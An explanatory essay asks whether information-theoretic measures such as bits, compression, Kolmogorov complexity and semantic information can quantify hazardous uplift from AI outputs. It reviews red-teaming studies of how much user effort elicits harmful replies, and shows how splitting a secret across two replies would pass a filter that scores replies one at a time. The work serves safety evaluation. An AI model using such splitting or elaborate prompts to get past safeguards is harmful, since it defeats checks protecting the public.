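# Whether Information Theory Can Measure Hazardous Uplift from AI Outputs and Training Data

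## What hazardous uplift is and what a bit measures

Hazardous uplift is how much an AI output or a training dataset increases the ability of a person or model to cause serious harm, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is what the same person or model could do without that output or dataset, for instance with web search alone. Uplift is a concern in AI safety because companies and governments worry that a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and write more of it) might help people do damage that was previously beyond them. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded information theory in 1948 to work out how much a telegraph or telephone line can carry. Engineers now use the theory's unit, the bit, for files, radio links and the training of language models.

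AI outputs and training datasets have a size in bits, so it might be possible to measure their uplift in bits too. This would cost little because it wouldn't require recruiting volunteers or convening a panel of experts. It is less clear that the result would measure uplift, because uplift and information are both comparisons and may not compare the same things.

### Uplift as a difference between two situations

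*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. It proposes comparing how much harm people could do with the model and without it, expressed as a ratio, whereas most safety tests check whether a model ever emits dangerous content. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, applies the same reasoning in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). One of its criteria for an extreme risk is that the model is more than an equally good substitute for a search engine. A dangerous fact that anyone can find in a library therefore gives little uplift.

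"Serious" harm has no agreed size. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The Frontier Model Forum mentions tens of billions of dollars and acknowledges that developers have no standard figure.

The choice of baseline can change the answer completely, and developers choose differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists the members' choices as of May 2025. OpenAI compared a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. Amazon used the research and tools currently available to the public. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, the version of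 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 still offers as a reference point a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023.

Measuring uplift against the tools available in a fixed year can lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring it against the tools available now. Suppose a door lock has ten switches, and ten AI models are released in turn, each revealing the position of one more switch. A company that compares its model with the previous one will always find a small increase and see no cause for alarm, but comparing the tenth model with the tools that existed before the first shows that it reveals everything needed to open the door. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". A fixed baseline year avoids it, but the assumed attacker, who has only that year's tools, becomes less realistic every year. The Forum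 treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

The definition has two further gaps that matter for measurement. Developers refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that they must use their own judgement about how much that is. The Forum also says that informational uplift alone may not be enough to produce a biological threat, because the actor (the person or group who might use an output to cause harm) still needs a laboratory and materials. If so, even a perfect measure of information would capture only one of several inputs to harm.

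### What one might want to score

People who talk about measuring uplift may mean the uplift from any of four objects. The smallest is a single output, such as one reply to one question. The second is a series of outputs, since an actor can spread a task over many questions and ask follow-ups. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that static tests miss the harms that arise in this back-and-forth. The third is a training dataset, which a model receives before any person does, so the uplift to measure is what the model can do after training on the data that it could not do before. The fourth is a whole model, including everything that an actor could get out of it.

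Scores for these objects can differ widely. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour) as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, with no added training data and no new fine-tuning. The two differ in how much they answer and who may use them. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. When OpenAI took the most frequent answer from 32 attempts and gave no credit for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%. When OpenAI instead counted every refusal as correct, which can only raise the score, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0%, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%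 for high capability.

So one set of weights yields 63.3%, 78.3% or 85.0%. The first two figures describe the outputs users of each product would receive, and the third is an attempt to describe the underlying model. None measures uplift, because the test has no comparison group of people working without the model.

### Bits, on a lock with 1,024 codes

The lock with ten switches can illustrate all the basic quantities. Each switch is up or down, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible codes. Suppose the owner chose one at random, so each has probability 1/1,024.

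A bit is the amount of information someone gains by learning which of two equally likely cases is true. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credits the word to J. W. Tukey and illustrates it with a relay, which has two stable positions and can store one bit. N relays together have 2ᴺ possible positions and can store N bits.

Surprisal attaches to one outcome. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that someone gave to what then occurred:

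s(x) = −log₂ p(x)

For any code on this lock, that is −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. In practice, the number is roughly how many binary digits a message takes in Shannon's coding scheme. A message of probability p takes about log₂(1/p) digits, so likely messages are encoded in fewer digits than unlikely ones.

Entropy is the average surprisal of a source:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With 1,024 equally likely codes, every outcome has the same surprisal, and the entropy is also 10 bits. Surprisal and entropy differ when the probabilities are uneven. Suppose half of all owners never change the factory code, while the other half choose evenly among the remaining 1,023 codes. The factory code then has a surprisal of 1 bit, every other code has about 11 bits, and the entropy drops to about 6 bits. A lock with 64 equally likely codes also has an entropy of 6 bits, but a burglar with one try would open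 only one in 64 of those locks, compared with half of the locks that often keep the factory code.

Mutual information measures how far, on average, observing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X once the receiver has seen Y. If Y is a hint that gives the positions of the first five switches, 2⁵ = 32 codes remain possible. That leaves 5 bits of uncertainty, so the hint supplied 10 − 5 = 5 bits. Shannon wrote the same difference, later named "mutual information", as the rate at which a noisy line transmits information, and called H(X|Y) the equivocation.

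His reason for subtracting bears directly on uplift. Suppose a line carries 1,000 random binary symbols a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. It transmits 919 bits a second, rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong. If the noise grows until the output is unrelated to the input, half of the symbols will still be right by chance. Counting correct symbols would then credit the line with 500 bits a second, even though the receiver could do as well by flipping a coin. The subtraction reduces that credit to zero. In the lock example, an informant who is right about each switch 99% of the time provides about 4.6 bits over five switches, and one who is right half the time provides none. Mutual information therefore includes a minimal baseline, which is what the receiver could have guessed from the starting probabilities. That baseline accounts for web search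 and textbooks only if the analyst adds them.

Cross-entropy loss involves two sets of probabilities: p, which describes how often things happen, and q, which describes what a predictor expects:

H(p,q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

Cross-entropy is the average number of bits a predictor needs to encode the data using its own predictions. In the town where half of the owners keep the factory code, a predictor that gives all 1,024 codes equal probability needs 10 bits per lock. One that has learned how often owners keep the factory code needs about 6, which is the entropy of the source and the lowest average any predictor can achieve. Language models learn in much the same way. The model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, the loss is the average surprisal of the pieces that actually follow, and training reduces the loss.

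All four formulas contain a probability, and people assign different probabilities, so a sentence has no definite number of bits until we specify whose probabilities we are using. A stranger who thinks all codes are equally likely gets 5 bits from the sentence "the first five switches are up". A former tenant who remembers the first three switches gets 2 bits, and the owner gets none. Someone who followed a bad tip and gave this arrangement only one chance in 1,024 gets 10 bits of surprisal, but still has 32 codes to try.

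Shannon gives a more extreme case, a machine that calculates the digits of π. The sequence has no element of chance, so its entropy is zero, and no channel is necessary because a second machine could calculate the same digits at the far end. He adds that this may be impractical, in which case an engineer may ignore the structure and treat the digits as random, at log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits each. The two treatments of the same digits differ in how much of their structure the engineer relies on, and therefore in what the receiving machinery has to be able to do.

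### Meaning and the engineering problem

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory. Messages often have meaning, he wrote on the first page, but the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". His reason was that a telephone line has to work for every message a caller might choose, and its designers can't know which one that will be. For the design, it matters only that the actual message comes from a set of possible ones.

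A year later, in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the mathematician Warren Weaver (1949) explained the theory to a wider audience and distinguished three problems of communication. The technical problem is how accurately symbols can be transmitted, the semantic problem is how precisely they convey the desired meaning, and the effectiveness problem is how effectively the received meaning affects conduct in the desired way. Weaver said that Shannon's mathematics applies in the first instance only to the technical problem.

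Weaver illustrated the gap with a sender who chooses between two messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes", and signals the choice with a single relay, open or closed. If both messages are equally likely, the choice amounts to one bit. Weaver warned against assigning that bit to either message, because information in this sense describes the whole situation of choice. (Surprisal does assign a number to a single message, but that number depends on the probabilities of all the others.) Likewise, if an AI system could give only two equally likely replies, a complete set of plans for the lock or the word "no", its reply would have an entropy of one bit.

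Hazardous uplift falls under Weaver's effectiveness problem, but Weaver had in mind a sender who wants to influence a receiver. When an actor misuses a model, the relevant goal is that of the actor, who receives the message, and the model's developer would prefer the message to fail.

Weaver argued that the theory of the technical problem is also, to a significant degree, a theory of the other two. Part of his case is sound, because any limit on symbols also limits what one can do with them. A reply that can take only 32 different forms cannot supply more than 5 bits about the lock, whoever reads it. The rest of his case is analogy. He imagined a "semantic receiver" that decodes the message a second time, to match its meaning to what the audience can take in, and he suspected that overloading an audience causes general confusion, just as overloading a wire does. He gave no formula for any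 of this, and spoke of a "vague feeling" about how information and meaning might be related. Later writers built theories of meaning to fill the gap. Weaver's argument does establish a limit on how much an actor can learn, but that does not limit harm, because someone may be missing only one crucial bit.

### Five tests for a measure

Comparing the definitions of uplift and a bit suggests what to require of any measure said to connect them.

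1. Does it compare with a baseline? Suppose that a sticker on the door already shows three of the five switches in the hint. Against a blank start the hint gives 5 bits, and against the sticker it gives 2. The mathematics can express this: write Z for what the baseline supplies, and use H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z) in place of H(X) − H(X|Y). Somebody must still decide what goes into Z, which is the dispute between 2021, 2023 and today over again.

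2. Does it depend on who receives the output? Official thresholds do. Anthropic has one threshold for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and another for a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The size of a text file is the same for both.

3. Does it add up correctly over several outputs? Shannon proved that the entropy of two events together is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and equals it only when they are independent. Two copies of the five-switch hint look like 10 bits if one scores them separately, and supply 5. Errors in the other direction are more worrying. Write the code on a slip of paper after flipping a coin for each switch and reversing the entry whenever the coin shows heads; then record the coin tosses on a second slip. Either slip alone gives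 no information about the lock, and the two together give all 10 bits. A filter that scores replies one at a time would pass both.

4. Does it give weight to rare but grave cases? The Frontier Model Forum holds that catastrophic potential can justify attention to scenarios that are unlikely. An average can bury them. A chatbot that reveals the full code in one conversation out of 1,000, and nothing in the rest, leaks 0.01 bits per conversation on average. So does a chatbot that leaks 0.01 bits every time, and that one barely improves anybody's first guess. Nor does the count register what is behind the door, since a garden shed and a bank vault with the same lock both come to 10 bits.

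5. Can anyone estimate it? The lock is easy because its probabilities are part of the story. Shannon likewise began from a set of events whose probabilities "are known". For a real actor facing a real task, nobody has such a list: not of the approaches the actor is considering, nor of how likely the actor thinks each one is to work. Nuclear engineers can draw on historical failure rates of components. As the Frontier Model Forum describes the state of the field in 2025, risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and where they do contain numbers, those often come from asking experts.

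## Counting the bits in an output or a prompt

The easiest way to measure an AI reply in bits is by its length. Computers usually store an English character in eight bits, so a reply of 6,000 characters, or about 1,000 words, comes to 48,000 bits. Three other measures count fewer bits when the text is more predictable: the size of the file after compression, the surprisal of the text under a language model, and the Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the text. None of the four requires anyone to understand the reply, so if they worked as measures of hazard, a company could score millions of replies overnight.

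### From file size to the shortest program

Gzip, a common compression program, replaces repeated strings with short pointers to their earlier occurrences and gives frequent characters shorter codes than rare ones. The score is the size of the compressed file.

A language model can also be used to compress text through arithmetic coding. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first symbol, divides that part in the same way for the second symbol, and continues to the end of the message. The width of the final interval is the probability the model gave to the whole message, and any number inside the interval identifies the message. Such a number takes about as many binary digits to write as the message has bits of surprisal. For the ten-switch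 lock, each switch halves the interval, so the final interval is 1/1,024 wide and the code takes ten digits.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, compared the two methods on a gigabyte of Wikipedia, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. gzip reduced the text to 48.1% of its original size, and Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9%. On random data neither saved anything, and Llama 2 made the file slightly larger (103.2%). The Llama 2 figures leave out the size of the model, so they apply only when the receiver already has it. Including the model's weights, about 14 gigabytes, raises the 8.9% to 1,408.9%.

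The count also depends on how much text comes before each character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds signs that models become nearly certain about the next character late in a long text. The later pages of an essay therefore tend to add fewer bits per character than the first page, regardless of topic.

Kolmogorov complexity does not use probabilities. Shannon's example of the digits of π shows the difference, because gzip finds no useful repetition in them but a short program can print as many as anyone wants. The exact complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a program in one language will run in another with an added interpreter of fixed length. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) quotes Kolmogorov's view that, for reasonable choices of language, the complexity of "War and Peace" is in effect unique.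 The constant hardly matters for a text that long, but it can be larger than a ten-bit lock code. In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) makes this objection to some published estimates for very short strings, which report complexities below about 20 bits using a method whose hidden constant is far above 100.

A worse problem is that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The obvious method is to run every program up to about the length of the text and keep the shortest one that prints it. But some programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify them (Alan Turing's halting problem), so a shorter program that is still running might eventually print the text.

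No program can calculate the complexity of every text. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a second program that goes through all texts in order and prints the first one with a complexity of at least a billion bits. The second program needs only the first program, a loop and the number one billion, which takes 30 binary digits. If the first program is comfortably shorter than a billion bits, so is the second, yet it prints a text that no program shorter than a billion bits can print. Otherwise, choosing a large enough number in place of one billion produces the same contradiction.

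We can approach the true value from above by running all the candidate programs for a thousand steps, then for a million, and so on, recording the shortest one that has printed the text so far. Its length never goes up and eventually reaches the true complexity, but nobody can tell when it has. Compressors and language models also give upper bounds, and do so faster. A compressed file and the program that unpacks it together form a program that prints the text, so the shortest program can't be longer than the two combined. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) warns that such a bound may be arbitrarily loose. Vitányi is less concerned about ordinary data, where he assumes that a good compressor finds most of the regularities and that there is no hidden structure like that in the digits of π.

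### Four messages to a burglar

Suppose a burglar at the ten-switch lock receives one of four messages: 6,000 random characters, each equally likely to be any of the 256 that a byte can hold; a harmless essay of 6,000 characters; the word "Yes"; or the code, 1101000110. For the two long messages, the table uses the rates that Delétang and colleagues measured. For the two short ones, it assumes a language model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, and gives all the lock's possible codes equal probability.

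| Message | Length (bits) | gzip (bits) | Language model (bits) | Kolmogorov complexity (bits) | Use to the burglar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 48,000 | about 48,000 | about 49,500 | almost certainly about 48,000 | none |
| Harmless essay | 48,000 | about 23,000 | about 4,300 | unknown; at most about 23,000 plus the unpacking program | none |
| "Yes" | 24 | 184 | 1 | at most 24 plus a constant | depends on the question |
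| Lock code | 80 | about 230 | 10 | at most 10 plus a constant | opens the lock |

(gzip enlarges the two short messages because every gzip file has a header and a checksum. The "almost certainly" comes from a counting argument that *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out: at least 99.9% of all strings of a given length have no description more than 10 bits shorter than themselves.)

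The random characters rank highest on all four counts, tied with the essay on length, and the two messages that could open the lock rank lowest. Reversing the ranking doesn't help, because "No" is about as short as "Yes", and the 1,023 wrong codes have the same length as the right one and the same surprisal for a model that doesn't know the code. Some wrong codes, such as ten zeros, compress better than others, but how well a code compresses is unrelated to whether it opens the lock. No formula that uses only these counts can distinguish the right code from a wrong one.

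Measures that separate structure from noise would score random characters, which nobody worries about, near zero. But they would presumably still score the essay above the code.

How much a "Yes" reveals depends on the question. If the burglar has asked "Is it 1101000110?", an honest "Yes" reveals the whole code. A burglar who was guessing among 1,024 codes gains 10 bits from that answer. The 1 bit computed with the language model in the table is also correct, but it doesn't measure what the burglar learned.

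An experiment with real models shows how much the value of a few bits can vary. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) gave problems in mathematics, science and programming to a small model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Haiku attempted each problem and wrote ten yes/no questions about its attempt. A stronger model, Claude Opus, answered them with access to the correct solution, and Haiku tried again. With the ten answers, Haiku then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and Opus could solve, depending on the test. The 7% was on competition mathematics, where a full reply from Opus averages about 18,000 bits by the paper's count.

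Haiku achieved much of the improvement without the ten bits from Opus. On number theory, it corrected 72% of the problems with Opus's answers and 67% when it answered its own questions, though there were only 12 problems. On competition mathematics, it did slightly better alone, at 10.8%. Opus's help made more of a difference on a Python programming test when Opus also wrote the questions. Haiku then corrected 51.5% of the problems, compared with 36.4% alone, but the questions also carry information to Haiku, so the total is more than ten bits. Going from 10 questions to 100 brought only small and inconsistent gains.

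Wordiness distorts the count for longer replies too. When Rinberg and colleagues asked the model to rewrite its solutions as succinctly as possible while keeping enough to infer the answer, the text shrank to about a quarter of its length. The number of bits needed to encode it only fell by about half, because each character of terse text is harder to predict. The longer version would therefore count as about twice as hazardous if hazard were measured in total bits, but less hazardous if it were measured in bits per character.

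### How much a user has to say

Bits may be more useful for measuring what the user has to put in than what the model puts out. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024) propose two measures of this user effort in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, later published in *EPJ Data Science* (2025). They reason that harmful text is more worrying if a short, simple request can elicit it than if the request has to be long and ingenious.

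Take a conversation in which the user's messages u₁, u₂, … uₙ alternate with the model's replies. Conversational Length (CL) is the total length of the user's side:

CL = L(u₁) + L(u₂) + … + L(uₙ)

For example, a user who asks for the capital of France and then for its population types 53 characters, or 424 bits. The Minimum Conversational Length of an output is the smallest CL of any conversation that makes the model produce it. The output can be an exact text or anything with a given property, such as being harmful. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) describes a similar measure, Cosma's "prompting complexity", the length of the shortest prompt that makes a fixed model produce a given text when it chooses words without randomness. Both measures replace the computer in Kolmogorov's definition with the model and the program with the prompt.

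Conversational Complexity (CC) replaces length with Kolmogorov complexity:

CC = K_U(u₁) + K_U(u₂|h₁) + … + K_U(uₙ|hₙ₋₁)

Here h₁ is everything both sides have said by the end of the first turn, h₂ by the end of the second, and so on. The subscript U means the user is the reference machine, so K_U(u) represents how hard it would be for this particular user to come up with message u. Minimum Conversational Complexity is again the smallest value over all conversations that produce the output.

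No one can run a program on a user, so Burden and colleagues substitute Llama 2 for the user and add up the surprisal of every piece of text the user typed, given what came before. This changes the measure from difficulty for a person to improbability under Llama 2. The choice of estimator can also matter. In one illustration, the user's side of three harmful conversations has a length of 2,224, 128 and 504 bits. The compressor zlib, which is closely related to gzip, ranks the 128-bit one as simplest, while Llama 2 and two other language models rank the 504-bit one as simplest.

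Burden and colleagues also estimated complexity turn by turn in the well-known conversation that the journalist Kevin Roose had with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. His early messages had low complexity, and the estimate rose sharply at several points where he was testing ethical boundaries. They acknowledge that the measure doesn't detect problematic ideas as such. An unusual but harmless question, such as one about gardening, would presumably raise the estimate too.

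The main data are about 40,000 red-teaming conversations from Anthropic, in which people tried to get harmful replies from early language models. Each conversation has a harmlessness score, and Burden and colleagues compared the most harmful fifth with the least harmful fifth. The harmful conversations tended to be somewhat longer and more complex, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Complexity (CC) and length (CL) had a correlation of 0.949, so length alone accounts for about 90% of the variance in complexity, and using a language model to estimate complexity added little to a character count on this dataset.

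One of the four types of model had no safety training. The other three used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it always had certain instructions; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that people prefer; or rejection sampling, which generates several replies and filters out the harmful ones. For each type, Burden and colleagues trained a classifier to predict harm from CC and CL alone. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

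| Type of model | Clearly harmful conversations | AUROC | Lowest CC of a harmful conversation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 1,401 | 0.818 | 43.7 |
| Context distillation | 6,211 | 0.737 | 52.5 |
| Human feedback | 158 | 0.622 | 56.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 22 | 0.455 | 73.5 |

The classifier worked reasonably well on the first two types. On the other two, its probability estimates were slightly less accurate than using the average rate of harm as the estimate every time, although 22 harmful conversations are too few to support a firm conclusion. The models where harm was rare are closer to what companies now release, so this is a discouraging result for using the measures as a filter. Burden and colleagues suggest using them only as a first pass, followed by closer checks.

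The last column gives the minimum complexity among harmful conversations with each model. A low minimum is a bad sign for the model, because it means that at least one harmful reply took little work to get. The classifier, by contrast, treats complex conversations as more likely to be harmful, because people had to work harder to get harmful replies. The minimum rises from 43.7 bits without safety training to 73.5 with rejection sampling (one sentence in the paper wrongly calls this a decrease). Part of the rise may be due to sample size, since the simplest of 22 conversations will usually be more complex than the simplest of 1,401. Also, three of the four minima come from conversations with sexual or offensive content, which is much less severe than the mass casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Nobody has shown that the minimum for serious harms follows the same pattern.

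Burden and colleagues go on to turn complexity into a risk score:

Risk = Σ 2^(−CC) · Harm(C)

The sum runs over all conversations C, and each additional bit of complexity halves a conversation's weight. The simplest harmful conversation therefore dominates the sum. The gap of about 30 bits between the first and last rows of the table becomes a factor of roughly a billion.

The formula assumes that users are exponentially less likely to type complicated messages. Burden and colleagues concede that this may be false, since some users deliberately write complicated messages to get past safeguards, but they argue that the score is still an upper bound. Leonid Levin proved that for any computable distribution of user messages there is a constant c such that no message has a probability above c · 2^(−K), where K is the message's Kolmogorov complexity. But nobody knows c, and it could be enormous.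 The theorem also applies to the true complexity, while Llama 2 gives an estimate from above. Overestimating complexity means underestimating risk, so the calculated score is no longer a safe upper bound. Copying adds to the underestimate, because once somebody has published a complicated request, anyone can paste it without effort, while Llama 2's estimate of its complexity stays as high as before.

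### What a low value shows

A low minimum is good evidence that harmful text is easy to obtain from a model, and a single short conversation can establish it. A high minimum is much weaker evidence of safety, because it comes from conversations that people happened to record, and there may be a simpler one that nobody has tried. It therefore can't certify that a safeguard is strong. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, by Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, instead calculates a statistical bound on the probability of a catastrophic reply over a specified distribution of conversations. A low bound offers some reassurance, at least for conversations that resemble the specified ones.

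Whether the text would help anyone is a separate question. Suppose a burglar asks three chatbots for a door code, and each answers with ten digits. The first makes them up, the second repeats what is already on a sticker on the door, and the third gives the real code, which the burglar could not have found elsewhere. The burglar's effort is the same each time, but only the third chatbot provides any uplift.

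Comparing the bits in the prompt with the bits in the output doesn't fix this. If a 50-bit request produces 5,000 bits of text, the model must have supplied most of the content, but the same is true when the text is a harmless essay on gardening. Requesting something as short as a lock code takes about as many bits as stating it, so the comparison reveals little about whether the model could supply the correct code.

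*The Value of a Prompt* does build in a baseline. For a model that answers without reasoning first, it values a prompt p by how much it raises the probability of a target text z:

value = log₂ [P(z|p) / P(z)]

A prompt that raises the probability from 1/1,024 to 1/2 is worth 9 bits. This figure compares the model's output with and without the prompt, but measuring uplift requires comparing what the same burglar could do with and without the model. Counting the bits a user would have to type into a search engine to find the same text could bring the measure closer to uplift. If that also took 50 bits, the model would have made the text no easier to obtain, however low its Minimum Conversational Complexity.

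## From bits to meaning and use

The right code for the ten-switch lock and a wrong one have the same length and the same surprisal. To distinguish them, a measure must account for what the message means as a claim about the lock. Philosophers began proposing such measures within a few years of Shannon's paper, and physicists later tried basing measures on what the information does for whoever has it.

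### Counting the possibilities a sentence excludes

In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), the philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined the content of a sentence as the set of possible states of the world that it excludes. They used artificial languages small enough to list every possible state. Their example is a census of three people, each male or female and young or old, which has 64 possible outcomes.

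Three propositions describe a lock with three switches: "switch 1 is up", "switch 2 is up" and "switch 3 is up". Each can be true or false, so the lock has 2³ = 8 possible states. "Switch 1 is up" excludes the four states in which that switch is down, and adding "switch 2 is down" excludes two more.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel then give every state a probability. If p(s) is the total probability of the states in which sentence s is true, their two measures of its content are:

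cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ p(s)

With eight equally likely states, the values are:

| Sentence | States excluded | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 is up or down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one switch is up | 1 | 0.125 | 0.19 |
| Switch 1 is up | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Switch 1 is up and switch 2 is down | 6 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Switch 1 is up, switch 2 is down and switch 3 is up | 7 | 0.875 | 3 |
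| Switch 1 is up and switch 1 is down | 8 | 1 | infinite |

The formula for inf looks like surprisal, but p(s) is how likely the sentence was to be true, while Shannon's p is how often a source sends a message. This solves the problem with the one-word reply "Yes". When "Yes" confirms a burglar's guess at the ten-switch code, its inf is 10 bits, however often the chatbot says yes to other questions.

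The two measures add up under different conditions. "Switch 1 is up" and "switch 2 is up" have an inf of 1 bit each and 2 bits together, because the two sentences are independent. Their cont values are 0.5 each but only 0.75 together, because both sentences exclude the two states in which switches 1 and 2 are both down. The theory also allows for a baseline, because it defines the information that sentence j adds to sentence i as the amount in both together minus the amount in i. Carnap and Bar-Hillel note that i will often stand for everything the receiver already knows. Someone who has read "switch 1 is up" on a sticker gains 2 bits from the small lock's full code instead of 3.

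A contradiction gets the highest score because it excludes all eight states. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this, writing that a contradiction "asserts too much" and is "too informative to be true". Semantic information in their sense doesn't have to be true, so a false sentence that excludes many states is highly informative. This is a problem for a measure of hazard, because all eight full codes get 3 bits although only one opens the door, and a reply that gives switch 1 as up in its first paragraph and down in its last would get an infinite score.

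At the other end of the scale, "17 × 19 = 323" gets zero, because it is true in every possible state. The theory describes an "ideal" receiver who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics. Suppose a burglar finds a note saying that the code of the ten-switch lock is 17 × 19 in binary, and a chatbot works out that this is 0101000011. The note has 10 bits and the chatbot's answer adds none, even if the burglar can't multiply. Carnap and Bar-Hillel acknowledge that such a sentence might carry a lot of information for some people in a different, psychological sense. That sense matters a great deal for uplift, since an actor may want a language model's help in working out what published facts imply.

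### Requiring the message to be true

In 2004 the philosopher Floridi, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, called the top score for contradictions the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. He blamed it on the decision to leave truth out of the definition. In his own theory, information has to be true, and the informativeness of a statement depends on its distance ϑ from the actual situation:

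ι = 1 − ϑ²

An exact description has a distance of 0 and an informativeness of 1. According to *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* (Coghill, 2025), the distance of a false statement is minus the share of its parts that are wrong, and the distance of a true but vague statement is the share of possible states in which it holds. Floridi sets the distance at −1 for contradictions and +1 for tautologies, so both have an informativeness of 0.

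Suppose the real code of the three-switch lock is up, down, up. The true statement "Switch 1 is up" holds in half of the states, so its distance is 0.5 and its informativeness is 0.75. The false statement "The code is up, up, up" has one of its three parts wrong, so its distance is −1/3 and its informativeness is 0.89, which is higher than the true statement's. Floridi doesn't count the false statement as information, but he allows that a false statement can be informative.

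This makes sense for some tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that 200 people will attend. The false statement that 201 will come is more helpful to the caterer than the true statement that between 100 and 200 will. But a burglar with only one try is certain to fail with the nearly right code, and has a one-in-four chance if he knows only that switch 1 is up.

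Coghill also disputes that Floridi's formula removes the paradox. Exactly one of the two parts of "switch 1 is up and switch 1 is down" is wrong, so its distance is −1/2 and its informativeness is 0.75, the same as for the true statement "switch 1 is up". Any such contradiction contains at least one true part, so it can never reach −1. But the code "down, up, down", which is possible but wrong about every switch, does reach −1, which Floridi's criteria reserve for contradictions. His way of calculating distance therefore doesn't give contradictions zero informativeness; he stipulates it. Coghill proposes a different geometry to fix this.

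For measuring hazard, the requirement of truth is more useful than the formula because it separates the right code from all the wrong ones. It also makes scoring harder, since the scorer must know the real code or try the door, so a company could no longer score millions of replies without someone who understands them.

Floridi took the link between information and truth partly from Fred Dretske, whose *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) sets a stricter condition. For Dretske, a signal carries the information that something is the case only if it makes that certain when combined with what the receiver already knows, and that knowledge alone would not. The definition therefore includes a baseline, the receiver's prior knowledge, but few real messages would provide the certainty it requires. An informant who is right about each of the ten switches 99% of the time, with independent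 errors, makes no switch position certain and so provides no information about any of them in Dretske's sense. Yet a burglar who follows the advice opens the door on the first try about 90% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess. Language models make mistakes, so a measure that counts only certainty would miss most of the help they provide.

### Scrambling what a system knows about its surroundings

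*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information without reference to sentences, as the information a physical system has about its environment that it needs to continue existing. One example is a bird that remembers where it hid food. If somebody moves the bird to a random forest, its memories no longer match its surroundings and it is more likely to die. Swapping rocks between fields, however, has little effect on how long they last.

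The method has five steps:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment. Choose a period of time, and a starting probability for every combination of their states.
2. Choose a "viability function", which measures how far the system still exists at the end of the period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use minus the entropy of the system's state. A living bacterium occupies a tiny fraction of the ways its atoms could be arranged, and a system with high entropy is unlikely to be in any such small set of states.
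3. Scramble everything the system knows. This means replacing the joint probabilities p(x,y) with p(x)p(y), which keeps the same systems and the same environments but pairs them at random. Let the scrambled and unscrambled versions run, and subtract the scrambled version's final viability from that of the unscrambled one. The difference is the value of the information.
4. Scramble only in part, by merging some states of the environment so that the system can't distinguish them. Try every possible way of merging.
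5. Among the scrambles that leave viability unchanged, find the one that preserves the least mutual information. The bits that remain are the amount of semantic information.

Suppose an animal knows which of two equally likely places has food, and also has 1,000 other bits of information about its environment. The mutual information is 1,001 bits, but only the 1 bit about food is semantic, because losing the other 1,000 would not affect the animal's survival.

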